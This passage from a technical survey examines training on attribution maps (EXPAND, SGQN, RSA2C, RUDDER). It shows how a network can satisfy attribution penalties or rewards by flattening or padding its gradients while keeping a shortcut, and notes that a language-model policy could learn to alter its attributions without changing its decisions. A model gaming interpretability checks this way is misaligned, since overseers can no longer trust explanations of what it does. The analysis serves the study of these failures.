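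$$L_I = \frac{1}{g}\sum_{j=1}^{g}\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\big|Q(s,a) - Q(\tilde{s}_j,a)\big|$$

EXPAND's loss amounts to a perturbation-based attribution penalty, because the difference inside this formula is the score that occlusion or object saliency would give to everything outside the boxes. EXPAND does this without ever computing an attribution map of the agent. If a trainer boxed the obstacle and blurred the lamp, the Q-values of a policy like L would change, and training would reduce that change. Unlike the gradient penalty, this loss covers a large change to the input, but only the kind that blurring produces.

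Guan and colleagues tested EXPAND on a simple taxi game and on Pong, Asterix, Enduro and the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. For most experiments they simulated the trainer, using trained agents to judge the actions and hand-written rules to draw the boxes. In the taxi game and Pong, EXPAND learned a near-optimal policy with about 35% fewer game steps and judgements than methods that used only the judgements. In Enduro it needed 80,000 steps to reach a score that another method reached in 120,000. In Montezuma's Revenge the boxes made no difference.

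These gains seem to come from the choice of regions, since blurring whole frames or cropping them at random did not help and sometimes made learning worse. Training a separate network to predict the boxes and hiding everything outside them helped only in Pong.

People also trained agents for Enduro, with three runs per method and at most 30 minutes of work per run. Because the software found and tracked the cars and lanes, trainers mostly had to remove irrelevant boxes. They gave an average of 2,026 judgements with boxes and 2,405 without, and the agents trained with boxes did clearly better. The trial covers only one game, but it suggests that marking regions need not take much extra time.

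Other methods don't need a person. *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning* (Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues, 2022) uses the network's own attributions to determine which pixels matter. Its agents use soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous actions that trains a policy (the *actor*) together with a network that estimates Q-values (the *critic*). The method, SGQN, computes an attribution map of the Q-value and turns it into a mask $M$ that keeps only the highest-scoring pixels. It then adds two losses.

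The consistency loss makes the Q-value depend on the pixels that the mask keeps:

$$L_C = \mathbb{E}\big[\big(Q(s,a) - Q(s\odot M, a)\big)^2\big]$$

The second loss trains the first part of the network, which turns the image into a list of features. SGQN blends the image with a random photograph and trains an added output to predict the original image's mask from the blend. The features therefore have to encode which pixels are important despite the distraction. Bertoin and colleagues describe a virtuous circle in which the first loss produces sharper maps, these maps serve as better targets for the second loss, and the second loss improves the features.

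They trained agents on five simulated control tasks, such as walking, with a fixed background. The "easy" tests replaced the background with a video, and the "hard" tests also replaced the ground and the shadows. The table gives the average score over the five tasks.

| Agent | Training background | Easy tests | Hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 543 | 321 | 126 |
| SAC with the consistency loss | 781 | 647 | 362 |
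| SAC with mask prediction | 940 | 789 | 375 |
| SGQN (both) | 938 | 906 | 747 |

The best previous method scored 468 on the hard tests. Training with either loss alone scored far below training with both, and mask prediction alone did slightly worse than an earlier method (430) that also trained on blended images but didn't use attributions. The gain therefore seems to depend on using both losses together.

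A high score here does not mean that SGQN removes shortcuts. If the policy depends on the lamp, the mask keeps the lamp, and hiding the obstacle changes nothing, so the consistency loss is zero. It is also zero for a policy that depends only on the obstacle. Only a policy that uses both has to pay, and the loss pushes it towards whichever feature already scores higher. Bertoin and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes reasonably good maps from the start. The benchmark mostly tests something else, namely whether new patterns in the background confuse an agent that never needed the background in the first place. (The shadows are a partial exception, since a shadow moves with the body and an agent might learn to read it.)

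SGQN computes its maps with guided backpropagation, whose edge-like maps failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation tests. Tracing edges may have helped SGQN. Most edges in these scenes probably belong to the moving figure, so a map that traced them would direct the agent's attention to the figure whether or not it described the network faithfully. Bertoin and colleagues say that any attribution method could replace guided backpropagation, but their main experiments all use it.

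### A teacher's attributions for a driving policy

In their October 2026 work on small robot cars, Yao and colleagues first train a *teacher* policy in a simulator with random changes to the scenery, then freeze it. They compute DeepLIFT maps of the teacher's wheel commands and use them to alter the images on which they train a new policy, the *student*. They want the student to be able to drive on a real track without training on real images.

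The alterations use the Fourier transform, which represents an image as a sum of waves. The strength of each wave (its amplitude) mostly affects lighting, contrast, texture and colour, whereas its position (its phase) carries most of the information about edges and shapes. The method randomly changes the amplitudes and keeps the phases, so a road may become darker or rougher but stays in the same place. If $I$ is the original image, $I^F$ the altered one and $\mathcal{A}_T$ the teacher's attribution map scaled from 0 to 1, the student sees

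$$\tilde{I} = I + (1-\mathcal{A}_T)\odot(I^F - I)$$

Pixels that scored 1 for the teacher stay the same, and pixels that scored 0 change fully. The changes begin only after the student has learned to drive on ordinary simulated images, and then gradually get stronger.

The student's loss also contains two attribution penalties. One punishes DeepLIFT scores in regions where the teacher's scores are low:

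$$L_{\text{out}} = \frac{\lVert(1-\mathcal{A}_T)\odot\mathcal{A}_S\rVert_1}{\lVert 1-\mathcal{A}_T\rVert_1}$$

where $\mathcal{A}_S$ is the student's map. The other pulls the student's whole map towards the teacher's. A third extra term keeps the student's actions close to those the teacher would take on the unaltered image. Computing attributions during training is expensive, so the method applies the attribution penalties only periodically and to a few images at a time.

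On two real tracks, the student drove an average distance of 9.95 when following the lane, compared with 3.49 for the teacher and 1.07 for a policy trained without visual changes. With obstacles on the track, the figures were 9.86, 2.81 and 1.20. The student's lead over the teacher was much smaller in simulation, at 11% without obstacles and 16% with them.

It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the attributions. The student's training added Fourier alterations, a protective mask, two attribution penalties and a term for following the teacher's actions, but Yao and colleagues compare only the three complete policies. Training another student with Fourier alterations over the whole image would show whether the mask helps. Each set of ten test runs also used a single trained policy, so the reported variation leaves out differences between training runs.

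The method also passes the teacher's mistakes on to the student. If the teacher braked for a lamp instead of the obstacle, the map would mark the lamp as important, so the lamp would stay unchanged while the obstacle's appearance could vary. The penalty would then discourage the student from using the obstacle. Training the teacher on varied scenery makes it less likely to depend on a particular texture, but does not remove the correlation between two objects that always appear together.

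### Shapley values as weights on the actor

*SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shan and colleagues, ICML 2026) uses attributions to control how the actor learns, instead of altering the input. Its method, RSA2C, computes Shapley values for a critic that estimates the value of the state, and gives features with high scores more weight in the actor's updates.

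The actor and critics are kernel models, not neural networks. Such a model stores a set of past states and computes its output for a new state from the stored ones, with more weight on those that are similar. RSA2C measures the similarity of states $s$ and $s'$ as

$$\kappa(s,s') = \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i w_i\,(s_i - s'_i)^2\Big), \qquad w_i = \max(\phi_i, \varepsilon_0)$$

where $\phi_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, based on its Shapley value, and $\varepsilon_0$ is a small minimum weight. Suppose two states differ by 1 in one feature and agree in the rest. If that feature has a weight of 0.01, their similarity is 0.995, and almost everything the actor learns in one state carries over to the other. If the weight is 4, their similarity is 0.135, and little carries over. The attributions thus decide which differences between states the actor treats as important.

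Li and colleagues do not feed the scores back into the critic that supplies them, because errors in the scores could then enter its value estimates and grow. The critic also learns faster than the actor, so the scores have time to settle before the actor changes much.

RSA2C has two versions, one that uses marginal filling of missing features and one that uses conditional filling. The labels in the paper's abstract are the reverse of those in its equations. The table shows returns averaged over ten training runs, where higher is better.

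| Method | Pendulum | BipedalWalker |
|---|---|---|
| RSA2C, marginal filling | −140 | 279 |
| RSA2C, conditional filling | −142 | 276 |
| Same model with equal weights | −693 | 265 |
| Same model without Shapley values | −719 | 264 |
| SAC (neural network) | −161 | 314 |
| PPO (neural network) | −205 | 202 |

The Shapley weights made a large difference on Pendulum and a small one on BipedalWalker. On the third task, which uses a simulated four-legged robot with 105 input features, all the kernel methods ended with returns of about 950 to 980, while SAC reached about 3,764. Li and colleagues attribute the lower returns to the limits of kernel models with many input features.

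Part of the Pendulum result may simply reflect the different scales of the three readings. The sine and cosine of the angle lie between −1 and 1, but the angular velocity ranges from −8 to 8. With equal weights, differences in velocity dominate the similarity. Any weights that corrected the scale might have helped, including ones set by hand.

The paper also claims that the weights make the policy more robust to noisy readings. On BipedalWalker, the strongest noise lowered the return of both versions by about 6 points, and SAC's by 62. But the model with equal weights lost less than 1 point, so the robustness on that task seems to come from the kernel model, not the attributions.

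In RSA2C, no person or teacher decides which features should matter. The scores describe what the critic uses to predict the return, which may differ from what the actor needs to choose an action. A very important feature can also have a negative score. For example, an obstacle lowers the value of the state, so a rule that clipped negative scores would give it the minimum weight, whereas taking absolute values would not. If a lamp predicts the return as well as the obstacle does, nothing in the critic's training favors using the obstacle over the lamp.

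### Attributions as rewards

The third route addresses delayed rewards. When a reward comes only at the end of an episode, it is unclear which earlier actions led to it. Methods that update each value estimate from the next one may need a number of updates that grows exponentially with the delay. Averaging the returns of whole episodes avoids this, but those returns vary a lot because they also depend on everything else that happens in the episode.

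*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) uses attributions to move the reward to the steps that caused it. A network is trained on finished episodes to predict the return from the whole sequence of states and actions. Each step's contribution to the prediction then becomes the reward for that step. The attributions explain the return predictor, and the features are the steps of an episode.

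In their preferred attribution, the network predicts the final return after every step, and each step's reward is the change in that prediction. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for opening a door that requires a key. The table shows how the method might divide the return in two episodes.

| Step | Prediction, with key | New reward | Prediction, without key | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the room | 2 | +2 | 2 | +2 |
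| Takes the key, or walks past it | 8 | +6 | 1 | −1 |
| Walks to the door | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tries the door | 10 | +2 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | | 10 | | 0 |

The agent now receives 6 points when it picks up the key, instead of having to connect the key with a reward two steps later. Ideally, each reward equals, on average, the difference between two consecutive Q-values of the original task. The agent then has no later reward to predict, so it can compare actions by averaging their immediate rewards.

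Arjona-Medina and colleagues also considered Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. Both use information from later in the episode, which adds noise because the same action in the same state could earn different rewards depending on what happened afterwards. They rejected plain gradients because a gradient measures only the effect of slightly changing an action and can miss an action that contributed a lot to the return.

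Attributions can wrongly credit later states. If the screen shows a key symbol from the moment the agent picks up the key, a predictor that takes the whole episode as input can use the symbol at the end instead of the pickup. Its prediction would be just as accurate, but the step that earned the reward would receive no credit.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that, in tasks without discounting, moving rewards within an episode does not change which policies are best. Each episode's total reward stays the same, so each policy's average return does too. Bad attributions can therefore slow learning, but they don't change the agent's goal. Training can still get stuck before the agent finds the best policy. An attribution penalty, by contrast, can change the goal. If someone marks an obstacle as irrelevant by mistake, the penalty will favour a policy that ignores obstacles.

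Arjona-Medina and colleagues report that, on artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned much faster than a method that averages whole returns, and exponentially faster than several other standard methods. Adding it to PPO also improved scores on Atari games, with the largest gains in games with delayed rewards.

*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes three later methods that do not need a separate attribution step. One trains a network to output a reward for each step so that the rewards add up to the episode's return. Another divides the return equally among the steps. A third fits the return using random subsets of the steps, which takes less computation but is less accurate than using all of them.

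The same idea can apply to a language model, which is a policy whose actions are tokens. In a common form of training, a *reward model* (a network trained on human preferences) gives one score to a complete answer. Attribution can divide this score among the answer's tokens, so that the language model receives a reward for each one.

RUDDER's guarantee carries over only if the totals of the token scores rank answers in the same order as the reward model does. Suppose the reward model scores two answers to the same question 6 and 5. Integrated Gradients divides the difference between an answer's score and the baseline's score among the answer's tokens. If both answers share a baseline that scores 1, the totals are 5 and 4, and the first answer still ranks higher. But if each baseline is a row of blanks as long as the answer, and these baselines score 3 and 1, the totals are 3 and 4, and training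 favours the second answer. Dropping negative token scores can also change the order, because an answer could then gain reward from a good phrase without losing any for a bad one.

Using changes in the prediction, as RUDDER does, removes the need for a baseline but requires scores for unfinished answers. RUDDER trains its predictor to estimate the final return at every step, but a reward model trained only on complete answers may give arbitrary scores to unfinished ones.

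In these cases the attribution explains the reward model, so a faithful attribution will pass on the reward model's faults. For example, if the reward model favours answers that begin with an apology, a correct attribution gives the apology a high score, and the language model learns more quickly to apologise than it would from a single score at the end. A high token score also doesn't explain why the language model wrote that token. Training can instead reward the policy when its own attributions fall on the right features, but the policy may then learn to change its attributions without changing its decisions.

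## Why can attributions improve while the decisions stay the same?

An attribution penalty on the lamp is meant to turn policy L into policy O. The penalty falls to zero when the lamp's attribution score does, but a policy with a score of zero can still drive into an obstacle whenever the lamp fails.

The usual loss depends only on the policy's outputs at its training inputs, but a gradient also depends on its outputs at nearby inputs, which training may never include. The gradient can therefore change while the policy's decisions on the training inputs stay the same.

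Reinforcement learning leaves the same freedom. If two policies give the same action probabilities in every state they reach, they reach the same states equally often and earn the same return, so training on reward doesn't favor either one. Exploration narrows the freedom somewhat, because an agent that acts randomly early in training meets states that the finished policy avoids. But if the lamp always works, the agent will never meet an obstacle with a dark lamp, however much it explores.

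### How much the data leave open

Anders and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem. Suppose each input has $D$ features, but the data vary in only $d$ independent directions and so form a $d$-dimensional surface $S$. Let $g$ be any network's output and $h$ any target map, with a chosen score $h_i$ for each feature. Then there is another function $\tilde g$ such that, for every $x$ in $S$,

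$$\tilde g(x) = g(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(\frac{\partial \tilde g}{\partial x_i}(x) - h_i(x)\right)^2 \le \frac{d}{D}$$

$\tilde g$ gives the same output as $g$ on all the data, while the mean squared error between its gradient and the target is at most $d/D$. Held-out test data lie on the same surface, so the two functions also have the same test accuracy.

The theorem assumes that the surface is smooth and that the derivatives of $g$ are bounded. It also rescales both maps so that every score lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The bound is useful only if $d$ is much smaller than $D$. For example, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, generated images of digits that have 1,024 pixels but vary in only ten directions. For these images, the bound is about 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of at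 most 0.1 per score.

The proof starts by choosing coordinates near a data point so that the first $d$ run along the surface and the other $D-d$ lead away from it. The latter are zero everywhere on the surface. One then defines

$$\tilde g(x) = g(x_1,\dots,x_d) + \sum_{i=d+1}^{D} h_i(x_1,\dots,x_d)\,x_i$$

On the data, $x_i$ is zero, so every added term is zero. But the derivative with respect to $x_i$ is $h_i$, so $D-d$ of the scores match the target exactly. Each of the other $d$ scores is off by at most 1, so the mean squared error over all $D$ scores is at most $d/D$. On a curved surface, these coordinates work only in a small patch, so the full proof smoothly blends many patches.

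The slopes along the data can't be changed, and each coordinate in the proof may mix many pixels. If the target differs from the original gradient mainly along the data, the new map can therefore match it poorly even when $d/D$ is tiny. The theorem also shows only that a suitable function exists, not that a network of a given size can represent it or that training would find it.

The driving example shows the construction on a small scale. Suppose the obstacle's closeness $x_1$ can now take any value from 0 to 1, and the lamp's brightness $x_2$ always equals it. The data then fill a line in a two-dimensional space. With $u = x_1 - x_2$, consider a policy whose logit difference for braking is

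$$8x_2 - 4 + 8u(1-u^2)$$

On the training roads $u$ is 0, so this policy, "tilted L", acts exactly like L. Close to those roads the last term is about $8u$, which turns $8x_2 - 4$ into $8x_1 - 4$, the formula for O. The gradient is therefore (8, 0), which attributes the decision entirely to the obstacle, and the policy ignores a slight dimming of the lamp, as O would. But if the lamp fails completely next to an obstacle, $u$ is 1, the last term is zero, and the vehicle drives on, as it would under L.

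Tilted L also makes Integrated Gradients misleading, because the path from (0,0) to (1,1) stays on the line where the two inputs are equal. Occlusion with zeros does reveal the problem, because setting the lamp to 0 produces the input on which the policy fails.

### Do a policy's observations fill so few directions?

The theorem concerns classifiers, but its condition may well hold for many policies. Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris (2025), in *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces*, studied the states that agents can reach while learning. They prove that these states lie on a surface whose dimension is at most a fixed multiple of the number of action dimensions, regardless of the number of sensor readings. The proof assumes a wide two-layer network, a deterministic environment with continuous actions, and some further conditions. Their estimates for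 four simulated control tasks agree with the bound.

Such a bound is more informative for some policies than for others. The simulated cheetah in these experiments has six motors and usually receives 17 input readings, so a multiple of six may not be much smaller than 17. If the same robot acted on camera images with thousands of pixels, the bound would leave almost every direction unconstrained. Atari frames are similar. In Pong, for example, the score and the positions of the ball and two paddles determine nearly everything on the screen.

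### A flat spot and a cancelling pair

Training on only two inputs, (0,0) and (1,1), leaves even more freedom than training on the whole line, since it doesn't fix any slopes. Suppose the lamp reading $x_2$ in policy L is replaced by $3x_2^2 - 2x_2^3$, which also equals 0 at 0 and 1 at 1. The logit difference becomes

$$8(3x_2^2 - 2x_2^3) - 4, \qquad\text{with slope}\qquad 48x_2(1-x_2)$$

The slope is zero at both training inputs, so the attribution penalty is zero too. But the decision still depends only on the lamp, and this "flattened L" makes the same choice as L for all four combinations of obstacle and lamp. Its output rises only between the two training inputs, with a slope of 12 halfway. Integrated Gradients adds up the slopes along the path from (0,0) to (1,1), so it still gives the lamp a score of 8.

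An attribution reward based on shares has a different weakness. Suppose the vehicle also has two speed readings, $v_1$ from the wheels and $v_2$ from a satellite receiver, which are always equal in training. Someone decides, sensibly, that the policy should use the obstacle and the speed but not the lamp. The reward is the share of the total absolute gradient that falls on these approved features. For policy L it is 0, because the only nonzero slope is the lamp's. Now add the speed readings with opposite weights:

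$$8x_2 - 4 + 100v_1 - 100v_2$$

The two new terms cancel on all the data, so every training decision stays the same. But the absolute gradients are now 0 for the obstacle, 8 for the lamp and 100 for each speed reading. The approved features account for 200 of the total 208, so their share has risen from 0 to 96%. Weights of only ±4 would have raised it to 50%.

The table compares this "padded L" with the other policies. The penalty is Ross and colleagues', summed over both training inputs before multiplication by $\lambda_1$. The next two columns use the gradient and the Integrated Gradients score of the logit difference at (1,1), and the last column applies when the speed readings are equal.

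| Policy | Penalty on the lamp | Approved share of the gradient | Integrated Gradients score of the lamp | Brakes for an obstacle when the lamp has failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0.98 |
| L | 119 | 0% | 8 | 0.02 |
| Flattened L | 0 | undefined (0 of 0) | 8 | 0.02 |
| Padded L | 119 | 96% | 8 | 0.02 |
| Tilted L | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0.02 |

An absolute penalty responds only to the lamp's own slope, so it misses flattened L but is unaffected by padding. A share is vulnerable to both changes because it can rise when the lamp's slope shrinks or when other slopes grow. In flattened L, an approved feature with even the slightest slope would have a share of 100%.

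The completeness check doesn't detect the padding either. If both speeds are $v$ and the baseline is 0, Integrated Gradients gives them $+100v$ and $-100v$, which cancel, so the total is still correct. Keeping only the part of the gradient that lies along the data would remove the padding, but would also give O, L and tilted L identical scores when the data fill the line.

The objective doesn't determine how the policy behaves away from the data, and several very different policies satisfy it equally well. The attribution software isn't at fault, because the slopes are correct derivatives of the functions in the table.

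*Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) shows that image classifiers can also be deliberately trained to produce different saliency maps while losing only about 2% in accuracy.

### Noise and wrong judgements

Attribution-based training can also go wrong because the scores are noisy, as sampled Shapley values are. If a feature's true score is $\phi$ and its estimate has a random error with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared penalty is $\phi^2 + \sigma^2$. If the size of the noise doesn't depend on the network's weights, the extra $\sigma^2$ is a constant, and training still moves the weights in the right direction on average. More samples or more training steps reduce the problem. They would not help with flattened L, where the lamp's slope is exactly zero however often one computes it.

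A person may also wrongly mark the obstacle as irrelevant. The penalty then works as intended, and the only real remedy is better annotations. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) found in experiments with classifiers that the quality of such annotations mattered more than their quantity.

The judgements behind flattened and padded L were correct, since lamps do fail and a driver should consider speed. The resulting vehicle is just as dangerous as one trained on the wrong judgement, but it is harder to diagnose. After a wrong judgement, the attributions show that the policy relies on the lamp, and anyone who knows that lamps fail can object. In flattened L, the policy still relies on the lamp, but the gradient no longer shows it.

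### Would ordinary training find such policies?

Training without an attribution term isn't designed to make a policy's attributions look good, and it mostly leaves the weights in the open directions at their starting values. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove this for small classifiers whose data lie on a flat surface. Each training step changes a hidden unit's weights by a combination of the training inputs. These inputs have no component that leads off the surface, so the part of the weights that does keeps its random starting value.

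The leftover slopes can be large. If $k$ of the $m$ hidden units are active for an input, and the data leave $\ell$ of the $D$ directions unused, then the part of the gradient that points off the data very probably has a length of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,D}}$$

With half the units active and 90% of the directions unused, this is about 0.47. Smaller starting weights or a strong enough penalty on large weights reduce it.

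Bordt and colleagues found a similar pattern in a more realistic network. On their ten-dimensional digit images, the part of the gradient along the data was on average 0.31 times as long as the whole gradient, compared with about 0.1 for a random vector. So roughly 90% of the gradient's squared length came from the part pointing off the data. The part along the data grew quickly at the start of training, then shrank as the network fitted the labels more closely. They also construct a classification problem where the standard solution makes no errors, yet the gradient points entirely off the data for almost half of the inputs. They say this can result from training alone, without any attempt to manipulate the explanation.

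These leftovers make attributions noisy without favouring the features that a person would approve of. An attribution penalty or reward does favour those features, and it acts directly on slopes that the usual loss ignores. Reducing a slope along the data may change the policy's answers and raise the usual loss, but reducing a slope off the data doesn't. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) makes this argument for penalties on the whole gradient, and concludes that sensitivity off the data is much easier to remove than sensitivity along it. A penalty may therefore first remove the part of the attribution that never affected a training decision, so the maps would look better before there was any change in what makes the policy brake.

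The same loophole appears when researchers try to train several models to rely on different features. One way is to require the models' gradients to point in different directions. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) notes that a model can meet this requirement with a gradient that points off the data manifold, which doesn't affect its predictions for natural inputs.

*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) provides direct evidence that training with a penalty can produce something like flattened L. A three-layer network learned to separate two classes of points in a plane, with a penalty on its gradient with respect to the vertical coordinate. A classifier that ignored this coordinate would have a vertical boundary. Without a penalty on large weights, the boundary was nearly vertical close to every training point but curved in between,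 so the vertical coordinate still affected the classification. Adding a strong penalty on large weights, which makes the function smoother, straightened the boundary.

Heo and colleagues also prove a version of this result for Gaussian processes, a type of statistical model with adjustable smoothness. Even if the slope on the irrelevant feature is zero at every training point, the output can change when that feature changes. Limiting this change requires a smoother function, but too much smoothing makes it harder to learn from the relevant features. For similar reasons, Ghitu and colleagues call the gradient at a single input a poor signal to optimise in a highly nonlinear network.

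Smoothness may help explain why the penalty worked so well on the handwritten digits with grey squares. The lamp had only two values in training, so a single curve that was flat at both values was enough to hide its influence. The square had ten shades, one for each digit, so a network that still used the shade would need a curve that was flat at all ten and changed between each neighbouring pair. Such a curve is probably harder to learn than reading the digit itself.

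Padding also makes the policy sensitive to small differences between the speed readings. With weights of ±100, a difference of only 0.04 changes the logit difference by 4, enough to cancel a clear decision to brake. If each reading had independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the noise alone would make the logit difference vary by about 1.4, and the usual loss would start to penalize the padding. A penalty on large weights also discourages padding, which adds 20,000 to the sum of squared weights, while the lamp's weight adds 64. But a deeper network can produce the same slopes with smaller weights. If one hidden unit receives the speeds with weights of ±10 and passes on its output with a weight of 10, the added squares total only 300.

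A network can also pad its attributions without a cancelling pair. If a pixel is always black in training and black is coded as 0, the weight on it never affects the output. A network with a separate weight for each pixel could raise the share of attribution inside the approved region by increasing such weights there. This is harder for convolutional networks because they apply the same weights at every position in the image.

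Flattened L therefore seems realistic when the training data leave wide gaps and nothing keeps the network smooth. Padded L requires both a reward based on shares and inputs that are redundant or constant, but cameras supply many such inputs. The theorem doesn't establish how often larger networks end up with either, so that has to be measured.

### Which kinds of Goodhart's law apply?

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In attribution-based training, the measure is the attribution and the goal is a policy that decides for the right reasons. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that pursuing a measure can break its connection to the goal.

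*Regressional* Goodhart comes from ordinary noise. Suppose a developer trains 20 policies and keeps the one with the best attribution score. Part of the winner's lead is probably luck. If real quality and noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, half of the lead is real on average, so choosing by the score still helps. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) likewise finds only a weak effect when the error in the measure is normally distributed. But if extreme errors are more common than extreme values of the goal, the highest scores can accompany worse results. Shares carry a similar risk, because a policy with enough padding outscores one with a modest real improvement.

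*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation leads to cases where the measure and the goal are no longer related in the usual way. Flattened L is an example. If a policy's logit difference is a weighted sum of the inputs, the lamp's slope is exactly its influence, so pushing the slope to zero removes the influence. A neural network's logit difference can be nonlinear, so the penalty can lead to a policy with zero slope at the training inputs and full influence between them. Similarly, an attribution method may pass every test on networks trained in the ordinary way and then fail on a network trained to have good attributions.

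In *causal* Goodhart, an intervention changes the measure without changing the goal, or changes how the two are connected. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters test scores, which doesn't help the students learn. Padding is much the same, because the weights on the speed readings raise the approved share without changing the lamp's influence. But reducing the lamp's weight in policy L lowers both its score and its influence, so an attribution penalty can also work.

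*Adversarial* Goodhart requires someone whose aims differ from those of the person who set the measure. The bank that adds taxes to its credit model to hide its use of gender is an example. Flattened and padded L can arise without such a motive, because training adjusts the weights in whatever way lowers the loss, even if the person who wrote the loss wanted exactly what it was supposed to measure.

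Adding a faithfulness score to the objective might not help, because training would then target that score too. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) show in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that text classifiers can score much higher on comprehensiveness and sufficiency without changing their predictions or explanations on ordinary text, because masked text is easy to recognise.

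## When training improves the attributions, does the model rely on different features?

Flattened L is a constructed example, so it shows only that a network could satisfy an attribution penalty and still rely on its shortcut. To find out whether this happens in practice, researchers have to measure both how far training moved the attributions and what the model does once the shortcut stops working. Several teams have done this for image and text classifiers, but there is less evidence about policies.

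### Shortcuts in a known place

Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, compared six methods that correct a classifier through its explanations. Two of their datasets, handwritten digits and pictures of clothes, had squares that indicated the label only in training, like those in Ross and colleagues' test. The third, ISIC19, consists of skin lesion photographs, some of which include a medically irrelevant coloured patch.

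The table compares ordinary training with training under a penalty. The gradient penalty is from Ross and colleagues, and the Grad-CAM penalty works the same way on Grad-CAM scores. The last three columns show the strength, in percent, of each attribution map in the region of the square or patch, so lower is better.

| Images and training | Test accuracy | Gradient | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
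| Digits, ordinary | 78.9% | 23 | 39 | 60 |
| Digits, gradient penalty | 98.8% | 0 | 13 | 32 |
| Clothes, ordinary | 58.3% | 25 | 35 | 58 |
| Clothes, gradient penalty | 89.4% | 0 | 24 | 27 |
| Skin lesions, ordinary | 88.4% | 33 | 35 | 64 |
| Skin lesions, Grad-CAM penalty | 88.4% | 12 | 1 | 35 |

Networks that never saw the squares reached 98.8% on digits and 89.1% on clothes, so the gradient penalty recovered all the lost accuracy. The penalty pushed the gradient scores to zero because it targeted them directly. Grad-CAM and LIME scores fell less, which Friedrich and colleagues describe as overfitting to the attribution method used in training. As in Ross and colleagues' experiment, test accuracy is better evidence than the attribution scores that the network stopped relying on the squares.

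A model's behaviour can also improve while its attribution map gets worse. One of the six methods, HINT, rewards Grad-CAM scores in the right region instead of penalizing them in the wrong one. On the digits, it raised test accuracy from 78.9% to 96.6%, although the Grad-CAM score in the square's region rose from 39 to 47. On the clothes, it didn't improve accuracy.

On the skin lesion images, the Grad-CAM penalty almost removed the patch from the Grad-CAM maps and roughly halved its LIME score, but accuracy stayed the same. This result is hard to interpret because ISIC19 has no version without patches to show how much they were lowering accuracy. The network may also have had other shortcuts. After training with the gradient penalty, one of the maps highlighted the dark corners of the photograph, a possible shortcut that Friedrich and colleagues had not suspected.

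### Shortcuts spread over the whole image

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, expected classifiers that generalise well to also have attributions in the right places. They trained networks to ignore everything outside a mask, then tested them on data that reversed the shortcut.

Viviano and colleagues started with artificial images that contained either one cross or two. In the training images, a small box appeared in one bottom corner when there was one cross and in the other bottom corner when there were two. The test images swapped the corners. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. An ordinary network scored 0 because it had learned only the box.

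On these images, AUC generally rose with the overlap between the attributions and the mask. The gradient penalties made training unstable and never reached the best performance, but they stopped the networks from relying on the box. The one exception to the pattern was a network that generalised well even though its Integrated Gradients maps still highlighted the box. It had been trained on images with all the pixels outside the mask shuffled, so it could not learn what the box predicted.

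Viviano and colleagues then built two tasks from chest X-rays. In one, the network had to detect an enlarged heart, and 90% of the patients with the condition came from one of two imaging centres. The mask was a circle that hid the edges of the image, because earlier networks had relied on patients' shoulders. In the other, the network had to detect pneumonia, and 90% of the positive cases had been X-rayed from the same side, either front or back. The masks were boxes around the signs of disease. Both test sets reversed the correlation.

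They compared five kinds of training with the ordinary kind. Besides Ross and colleagues' penalty and training on shuffled images, they tested *GradMask*, which penalises the gradient of the difference between the two logits outside the mask. Their own method, *ActDiff*, doesn't use attributions. It adds to the usual loss the term

$$\lambda\,\big\lVert o(x_{\text{masked}}) - o(x)\big\rVert_2$$

where $o$ is the activation of a late layer and $x_{\text{masked}}$ is the image with the pixels outside the mask shuffled. The network therefore has to represent both images in the same way. In *adversarial* training, a second network tries to tell the two representations apart, and the classifier learns to prevent it.

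The table gives averages over ten runs. Viviano and colleagues calculated the overlap by selecting the highest-gradient pixels, as many as there are pixels in the mask, then dividing the number of pixels in both sets by the number in either.

| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled images | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
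| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

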